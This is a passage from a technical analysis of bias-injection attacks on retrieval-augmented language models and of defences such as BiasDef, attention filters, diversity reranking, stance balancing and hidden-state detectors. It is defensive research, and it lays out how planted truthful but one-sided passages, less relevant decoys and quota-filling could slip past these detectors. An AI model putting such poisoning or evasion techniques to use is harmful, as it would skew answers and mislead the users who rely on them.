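Such removals can damage answers that depend on several documents, as answers to HotpotQA questions often do. With no planted text in the context, the version of the filter that counts the top five tokens cut Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA from 51% to 40% and Llama 2's from 36% to 27%. The version that counts every token left both models' accuracy unchanged. The results don't show which passages the filter discarded, so some of the loss may have other causes.

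With bias injection, this mistake could help the attacker. The variance doesn't depend on which passages are planted. If one passage draws four times as much attention as each of the other nine, the variance is 48, whether that passage is the only planted one or the only benign one.

Suppose nine of ten passages on the HPV vaccine are planted reports of fatigue, and the tenth gives the rate of fatigue among unvaccinated teenagers. If the model uses that rate in its answer, it may attend to the tenth passage far more than to any of the others, which all make much the same point. The filter would then remove the only passage that puts the reports in context. Because it can remove only one passage, all nine planted reports would remain.

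The same thing can happen without an attacker. Nine passages might discuss the climate benefits of emissions rules and one might discuss the effect on jobs. If the answer covers jobs, the model has only that one passage to draw on. Filtering out the outlying passage will often remove an error on a factual question, but on an open question it can remove a point of view and make the answer more one-sided. Choudhary and colleagues tested only questions with a correct answer, so they did not measure how often this would happen.

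### Three possible explanations

The lack of trigger tokens can't fully explain why the filter misses Wu and Saxena's passages, as their wording suggests, because the filter catches many other false passages that have no trigger. When Choudhary and colleagues tested RAG Paradox on RealtimeQA with Mistral, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 35% to between 4% and 5%. It cut the Misinformation Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 33% to between 2% and 9%. Both attacks plant ordinary-looking text that supports a wrong answer.

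The filter was less reliable against CorruptRAG, another attack that uses false content. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, that attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 15% to 39% of the time with one. The filter still prevented a large share of the successes, even though the attack has no trigger to detect.

Another possible explanation is that the planted passages are too numerous to stand out as outliers. This accounts well for Wu and Saxena's tests with five or ten planted passages, where almost everything in the context leaned the same way. But it would apply equally to a context full of falsehoods, and it doesn't explain why the filter would miss a single biased passage.

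The lack of a single correct answer explains more. Without one, the benign passages may disagree, a planted passage doesn't have to override them, and the answer can combine material from many sources. This also explains why the filter might remove an honest dissenting passage. But the explanation is weaker for vaccine safety than for carbon taxes, because vaccine safety is a less open question.

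The table applies these explanations to four cases. None of the planted passages in it contains a trigger.

| Planted material | Are planted passages a minority? | Is there one correct answer? | What the AV Filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false passage in ten | Yes | Yes | Usually removes it, according to tests |
| Mostly false passages | No | Yes | Likely to fail |
| One truthful, one-sided passage among varied ones | Yes | No | Uncertain |
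| Mostly truthful, one-sided passages | No | No | Likely to fail |

The most informative experiment would place one truthful, one-sided passage among nine varied ones, because it would show whether the lack of a correct answer is enough to defeat the filter. If most of the passages were planted, the filter could also fail because there was no outlier, and we couldn't tell which was the cause.

The filter never checks whether a passage is true, so truthfulness doesn't directly explain why it misses bias injection. If an attacker planted a passage with a museum's real closing time and no other passage gave one, the filter might well remove it. Truth does protect a planted passage from fact-checkers, and it helps the attacker indirectly on open questions, where true statements on both sides can appear together without obvious conflict.

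### What a perfect measure of influence could tell

Attention is only a proxy for influence, so a better measure might seem to solve the problem. Choudhary and colleagues write that the ideal measure would be the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer when a certain passage is present. For an open question, a defender could measure the effect on stance instead:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PS}(a)\mid R]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PS}(a)\mid R\setminus\{z_i\}]$$

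Here $R$ is the retrieved set, $z_i$ is one passage in it, and $a$ is the model's answer. The expectation averages over the answers the model might write. Suppose a defender could compute this exactly.

Suppose a model averages the positions of five passages. Three have a score of 0, and the other two are reports on job losses, each with a score of −0.2. An industry association published one report openly, and an attacker planted the other. The answer's score is −0.08. Removing either report changes it to −0.05, so each has an influence of −0.03. The measure correctly shows that both reports pushed the answer equally in the same direction, but it doesn't distinguish the planted report from the other.

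A more sophisticated detector has the same limitation if it uses only the question, the passages and the model's computation, because it must produce the same result for the same text in the same place, regardless of who put it there.

Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as a shift away from what the system would have retrieved or answered without the attacker, and they deliberately avoid any reference to a neutral position. By this definition, someone who secretly planted passages to balance a lopsided collection would also be attacking it. The defender in Choudhary and colleagues' distinguishability game could pick the more one-sided of the two retrieved sets, but a deployed filter has no second set against which to measure a shift.

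It can be appropriate for one source to influence an answer much more than others. A trial with thousands of participants should affect an answer about vaccine safety much more than a few parents' reports do. A perfect measure of influence would rank the trial highest, and a filter that flagged high influence would remove the best evidence in the set.

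## Signals that can reveal one-sided evidence

The AV Filter looks for a passage that dominates the answer. When five passages all support the same side, none has to dominate, but the set is still one-sided. A defender can look for this imbalance by comparing the passages' stances. The comparison doesn't require attention weights or a single correct answer.

Detecting one-sided evidence requires something to compare the set of passages with. Five passages supporting a proposal could mean that an attacker has crowded out the opposing ones, or that most honest sources support it. BiasDef, which Wu and Saxena propose as a defence against their own attack, compares the most relevant passages with slightly less relevant ones. A later defence by Yang and colleagues aims for an equal split between the two sides.

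### How BiasDef works

BiasDef sits between the retriever and the language model. The retriever fetches four times as many passages as the model will receive, for example, 20 candidates for a set of five. BiasDef computes each candidate's similarity to the question and its polarization score. The defender doesn't have the passages the attacker used to find the main axis of disagreement, so BiasDef computes a new axis from the candidates' embeddings.

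The planted passages should be both the most relevant candidates and the most slanted. To find them, BiasDef lowers a similarity threshold $t$ from 1 to 0, which moves candidates one by one from a lower group to an upper group. At each step it sorts the polarization scores of both groups into $m$ bins and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

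$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}P_t(i)\,\log\frac{P_t(i)}{Q_t(i)}$$

Here $P_t(i)$ is the share of the upper group that falls in bin $i$, and $Q_t(i)$ is the same share for the lower group. The divergence is zero when the groups have the same distribution and large when the upper group is concentrated in bins that are nearly empty in the lower group. BiasDef adds a small constant to every share to avoid division by zero.

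In an example with 20 candidates and three bins, for opposing, middling and supporting passages, the five most relevant passages are planted and all supporting. Of the 15 benign passages, five are opposing and ten are middling. With a constant of 0.01, the divergence is 2.5 when the upper group holds four of the planted passages, rises to 4.5 when it holds all five, and falls to 3.4 when a middling benign passage joins them. BiasDef cuts at the peak and treats the passages above the cut as suspects.

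Two corrections follow. A benign passage can be relevant enough to land above the cut, so BiasDef clears the suspects whose polarization scores are closest to the lower group's, for as long as this increases the divergence. A planted passage can also land below the cut. BiasDef therefore adds any candidate $d$ that is close to the suspects in embedding space, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(E(d)-\mu)\,V^{-1}\,(E(d)-\mu)^\top}<T$$

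Here $\mu$ is the mean of the suspects' embeddings, $V$ is their covariance matrix, and $T$ is a tuned threshold. A gap counts for less in directions where the suspects vary a lot. The model then receives the five most relevant candidates that are not suspects.

This formula doesn't work as printed. The matrix $V$ has an inverse only if there are more suspects than entries in an embedding, but embeddings have hundreds of entries and there are only 20 candidates. A working version needs a substitute for the inverse, and the choice of substitute could affect which passages the filter catches.

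### Perfect separation

Wu and Saxena prove that the divergence has a local maximum at the threshold that separates planted passages from benign ones, provided that two conditions hold. Every planted passage must be more similar to the question than every benign one, and the planted polarization scores must all lie above or all lie below the benign ones. A higher threshold leaves a planted passage in the lower group, which makes the groups more alike, and a lower threshold dilutes the upper group with benign passages.

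The theorem applies to a question only if every passage planted for it meets both conditions. In the main experiment, 75% of the passages planted for the negative side met both, as did 78% of those for the positive side. If each passage had an independent 75% chance, all ten would meet both conditions for only about 6% of questions. The passages for one question probably succeed or fail together, so the real figure should be higher, but still far below 75%.

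The theorem also assumes bins narrow enough that planted and benign passages never share one. But if the bins are so narrow that every passage has its own, the two groups never overlap, and the smoothed divergence depends almost entirely on the size of the upper group. It is then highest when that group contains a single passage, regardless of where the real boundary is.

Unlike the AV Filter, BiasDef's published algorithm has no threshold below which it keeps all the passages. Every candidate set has a cut with the highest divergence, so BiasDef can remove passages even when there is no attack. In unattacked sets, the share of retrieved passages that were relevant fell from 64% to 55%.

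### Results on WIKI-BALANCE

The table compares BiasDef, three older methods and no defence when the attacker plants five passages. Each cell gives the result for the negative direction, then the positive. Answer shifts are in score units because the published percentages use a different baseline for each method.

| Method | Planted share of retrieved set | Relevant benign share | Answer shift |
|---|---|---|---|
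| No defence | 93% / 92% | 6% / 7% | 0.075 / 0.122 |
| MMR | 22% / 23% | 26% / 27% | 0.047 / 0.064 |
| SMART | 21% / 21% | 26% / 27% | 0.045 / 0.059 |
| BRRA | 19% / 19% | 5% / 6% | 0.071 / 0.117 |
| BiasDef | 15% / 15% | 41% / 42% | 0.019 / 0.008 |

BiasDef removed every planted passage for about 73% of questions. It added 465 milliseconds on average, while the model took several seconds to write an answer.

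Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef cut the PS shift of answers 8.8-fold compared with no defence. This figure seems to be the average of six ratios, one for each combination of direction and number of planted passages. The ratios range from about 3, for a single passage planted for the negative side, to nearly 20, for a single passage planted for the positive side. Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to settings where the remaining shift is tiny. Summing the shifts across all six settings before dividing gives a reduction of about 6.3-fold, which is still large. By the paper's own calculation, the reduction was 5.5-fold on HotpotQA and 2.7-fold on Reddit-Dialogues.

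BiasDef gets better as the attacker plants more passages, because a larger group forms a clearer cluster, whereas the AV Filter gets worse. Among negative passages with both target properties, 29% evaded BiasDef when planted alone, 20% when there were five and 11% when there were ten.

A single planted passage is harder to catch. It evaded the filter 26% to 29% of the time if it had both properties, and 86% to 93% if it lacked at least one. Given how common the two kinds were, a little over 40% of single planted passages should have escaped. But the reported planted share with one passage is 4%, which means that the planted passage took one of the five places for only 20% of questions. Some of the passages that escaped may have ranked too low to reach the model, but that can't easily explain why about half of them are missing, since a single planted passage nearly always reached the top five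 when there was no defence.

### One score for the attack, the defence and the test

In this evaluation, the attacker uses the polarization score to choose an extreme passage to imitate, BiasDef uses it to find the planted passages, and the researchers use it to measure how far the answers moved. If the score misses some kind of slant, the attack won't produce it, BiasDef won't check for it, and the measurement of the answers won't include it.

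The evaluation isn't completely circular, because the attacker in the experiment used a different encoder from the retriever's and didn't know the defender's axis. The score also agrees closely with GPT-5.2's stance ratings, which supports the metric but not the defence. A stronger test would have people, or a model that never sees the polarization scores, judge the stance of answers with and without BiasDef.

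An attacker who knew about BiasDef would probably not plant passages that fit its assumptions so well. The evasion rates suggest that a passage with only one of the two properties would usually evade detection. An attacker could also add less relevant decoys that support the same side. In the example with three bins, putting five such decoys in the lower group in place of five benign passages would cut the divergence at the right threshold from 4.5 to about 1.0. The Mahalanobis step might catch some of the decoys, but this attack remains speculative. Wu and Saxena don't define a formal contest between attacker and detector, because they don't expect either side to have a large advantage over the other when both know the detector's statistic.

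In a "confusion attack", the attacker plants conflicting passages to make answers vague or contradictory. A detector of one-sided evidence wouldn't be expected to flag a set with strong passages on both sides.

### Diversity reranking

An older way to keep similar passages from filling the context is to reward variety. *Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) picks passages one at a time. From the candidates $R$ that are not yet in the selected set $S$, it takes the passage with the highest value of

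$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(d,d_j)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the question and the second penalises similarity to a passage already chosen. Both research teams set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the terms equal weight.

MMR can exclude relevant passages along with planted ones. For example, if MMR has already picked one planted passage, a second one with a similarity of 0.88 to the question and 0.85 to the first scores 0.015. A useful benign passage, with similarities of 0.60 and 0.40, scores 0.10. But a barely relevant page, with similarities of 0.35 and 0.05, scores 0.15 and ranks above both.

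SMART uses the same idea with more information. It combines each passage's relevance, the similarity between passages, and a language model's estimate of which passages contradict each other into a matrix, and favours sets of passages whose matrix has a large determinant. For two equally relevant passages with similarity $s$, ignoring contradictions, the determinant is $1-s^2$. This is 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9 and 0.96 when $s$ is 0.2, so near-duplicates score badly.

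MMR and SMART both greatly reduced the planted share on WIKI-BALANCE, but even without an attack, they lowered the relevant share from 64% to 34% and 35%, respectively. They also seldom remove the last planted passage, because they start with the candidate most similar to the question, which is often planted. That passage alone makes up 20% of a five-passage set, close to the 21% to 23% in the table.

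Passages can differ in content and still take the same stance. For example, three passages against emissions rules could discuss jobs, energy prices and foreign competition. MMR might select all three because they would have little wording in common.

### The odd BRRA result

Wang and colleagues proposed the BRRA defence against their own attack of the same name, which amplifies stereotypes. The defence's retrieval step adds random noise to the question's embedding several times, retrieves passages for each noisy version, and favours passages that appear often and rank highly. The defence also gives the model fairness instructions based on the retrieved documents and picks the fairest of several answers. Wu and Saxena tested only the retrieval step, so their results don't show how well the whole defence works.

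The BRRA row in the table doesn't make sense as it stands. With five planted passages, only 19% of the retrieved set was supposedly planted, yet the answers shifted almost as far as with no defence, and the average score of the retrieved passages moved about as far. If 19% of the passages were planted and 5% were benign and relevant, about three quarters must have been irrelevant, and irrelevant passages would be unlikely to lean so consistently towards the attacker's side.

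A calculation error would explain this. With one, five and ten planted passages on the negative side, the reported shares of planted passages are 4%, 19% and 20% with BRRA and 19%, 93% and 98% with no defence. Each BRRA figure is almost exactly a fifth of the corresponding figure with no defence, as if someone had divided twice by five, the number of retrieved passages. Multiplying the BRRA figures by five gives 20%, 95% and 100%, which fits the other BRRA results well.

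If that is what happened, BRRA's retrieval step gave almost no protection, and BiasDef would look better than its paper claims. The paper reports that BiasDef retrieves 15% fewer planted passages than the best rival, which it identifies as BRRA. The same calculation against SMART gives about 47%.

Wu and Saxena explain BRRA's weakness by arguing that noise barely changes the direction of a vector with many dimensions, so the similarity between the original and noisy vectors stays above 0.9. But they used noise with the same length as the question's vector. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so the similarity should be about $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. The ranking can still stay much the same, because the noise is also nearly perpendicular to the passages' vectors and adds little to their scores.

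### Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published the Stance-Balancing Middleware, a defence that balances supporting and opposing documents rather than trying to identify the passages an attacker planted. A small classifier, with 355 million parameters, labels each of the 20 most relevant documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The middleware then selects the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If any kind is missing, it searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank. It also adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced and tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

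The table gives the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers at the highest level of poisoning, where 0 is neutral and +1 is fully supporting.

| Planted documents | No defence | Warning only | Balanced set only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing produced most of the improvement. The warning helped less because it can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. Across four levels of poisoning in both directions, the complete method brought the average 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero, though the two results at the lowest level could be due to chance.

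Some skew remained in the other four models. When the planted documents were supporting, these models scored between +0.045 and +0.063 with the full defence, and three of the four were clearly above zero. Even an average of exactly zero wouldn't prove that the answers were balanced, because strongly supporting answers to some questions could cancel out strongly opposing answers to others.

A comparison with MMR shows that removing planted documents and correcting stance are different tasks. When the planted documents were opposing, MMR let through 0.90 of them per question and the balanced set let through 0.99, but the answers scored −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with the balanced set. The middleware can leave a planted document in place as long as the other side also has its two documents. The experiments don't test whether an attacker could exploit this by filling the opposing side's quota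 with weak arguments.

The method depends on the classifier, which labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. Most of its errors confused support with opposition, and 23% to 30% of the final sets contained at least one mislabelled document. For one question about electronic voting machines, two planted documents supported the machines by criticising online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposing the machines because of that criticism. The balanced set ended up with four planted documents, one more than with no defence.

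Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a GPU, about 1.5% of the time the model took to write an answer. On a CPU it took 954 milliseconds, or 16%. The middleware doesn't call the large model again.

The evaluation is less circular than BiasDef's, because GPT-5-mini judged the answers and a separate classifier chose the documents. The classifier's training data also excluded the test topics. However, that data and the arguments behind the planted documents both came from ProCon, so the classifier might do worse on a newspaper column or a forum post.

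### Hidden-state detectors

In Gupta and Tembey's tests, a model's hidden vectors revealed ignored instructions that its attention weights didn't. Hidden vectors might also reveal a one-sided context when attention weights don't.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, used hidden vectors to detect poisoned answers in RAG. They took the model's vectors at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, and trained a neural network to place correct and poisoned cases far apart. For a case $x_a$, another of the same kind $x_p$ and one of the opposite kind $x_n$, the training loss is

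$$\max\left(\mathrm{Dist}(x_a,x_p)-\mathrm{Dist}(x_a,x_n)+\text{margin},\,0\right)$$

The loss is zero once the opposite case is farther away than the similar one by at least the margin. RevPRAG gives a new answer the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

The detector caught about 98% of poisoned answers on three question sets. Its false alarm rate was mostly around 1% to 2%, though it reached 7% for one model. It worked about as well with one planted text among five as with five, so unlike the AV Filter, it doesn't need the planted passages to be a minority. It was tested on models that are now old, from GPT-2 XL to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The detector also needs access to the model's internal vectors.

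These results are little evidence about bias injection because of how Tan and colleagues labelled the training cases. A "correct" case had accurate documents and a correct answer, while a "poisoned" case had planted documents and the attacker's answer. The network could have learned to detect signs of a wrong answer, signs of the planted text or both. Truthful passages that only shift the emphasis of an answer might produce neither kind of sign.

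RevPRAG also caught over 98% of the poisoned answers in a test on 3,000 open-ended questions, such as how to make a relationship last. The attacker still had a target response for each question, so the test is less like bias injection than it might seem. An attack counted as successful if the answer's embedding was similar enough to that response.

Researchers could retrain such a detector on balanced and one-sided contexts, and it may well learn to tell them apart, because a model has to represent the stance of its documents in order to follow it. But the detector would be recognising one-sidedness, which the middleware's small classifier already recognises from the text, without access to the model. Retraining would be worthwhile only if the detector caught slants that the classifier misses.

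### Where a passage came from

None of these methods can distinguish an attacker's passage from an honest one with the same text, but *provenance* (who added a passage, when and from where) might. Vector databases already store a reference to the original document alongside each embedding, so an operator could attach provenance to that reference. For example, five one-sided passages that one new account uploaded in an afternoon deserve more suspicion than five that came from separate publishers over ten years.

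Provenance is only circumstantial evidence, though. An honest campaign group might upload all its reports at once, and a patient attacker could spread passages over several websites or make small edits to Wikipedia. A well-known publisher can also be one-sided. Provenance is probably most useful for counting the independent sources in a set, so that five passages from one author don't count as five opinions.

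### False balance

Answers to some questions are one-sided because the evidence is one-sided. If 18 of the 20 most relevant documents say that the HPV vaccine is safe and two say that it isn't, an equal quota for each side raises the doubters' share of the model's context from 10% to 40%. This is *false balance*, in which two positions look evenly matched although the evidence strongly favours one.

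Searching down to rank 50 could make this worse. Suppose an attacker's passage against the vaccine ranks 40th, too low to reach the model in an ordinary system. If it is one of only two opposing documents in the first 50, the defensive middleware will pass it to the model.

BiasDef has no quotas but could make a similar mistake. Pages from health agencies answer the question about the vaccine directly, and nearly all agree. If less relevant pages are more mixed, the agencies' pages will be the most relevant and the most one-sided, which is the pattern BiasDef treats as an attack.

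Yang and colleagues limit their method to controversial questions that have no universally accepted answer and more than one position supported by evidence. This largely answers the objection about false balance, provided the system can recognise such questions. Public argument is a poor guide, because people argue fiercely about vaccines even where the medical evidence is strong. If the system mistook a settled question for a controversial one, it would create false balance again.

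Another reply is that including a passage doesn't mean endorsing it. A capable model could use the opposing documents to explain why their evidence is weak, and under the warning in the prompt, it has to give a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested". In a test without poisoning, the middleware raised GPT-5.4's average rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while the ratings for accuracy and source support barely changed. But all the questions in that test were controversial, so it doesn't show what happens when one side is mostly wrong. The stance score wouldn't either, because it counts any distance from zero as bias, so a model that moved from a well-supported answer to a neutral one would appear to improve.

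An operator could instead match the quotas to the balance of a collection that experts have reviewed. If 18 of its 20 documents on a question support one side, that side might get four of the five places. Attackers must not be able to write to the collection, and someone has to keep it up to date. This method also still gives every document equal weight, whether it is a trial with thousands of participants or a short opinion piece.
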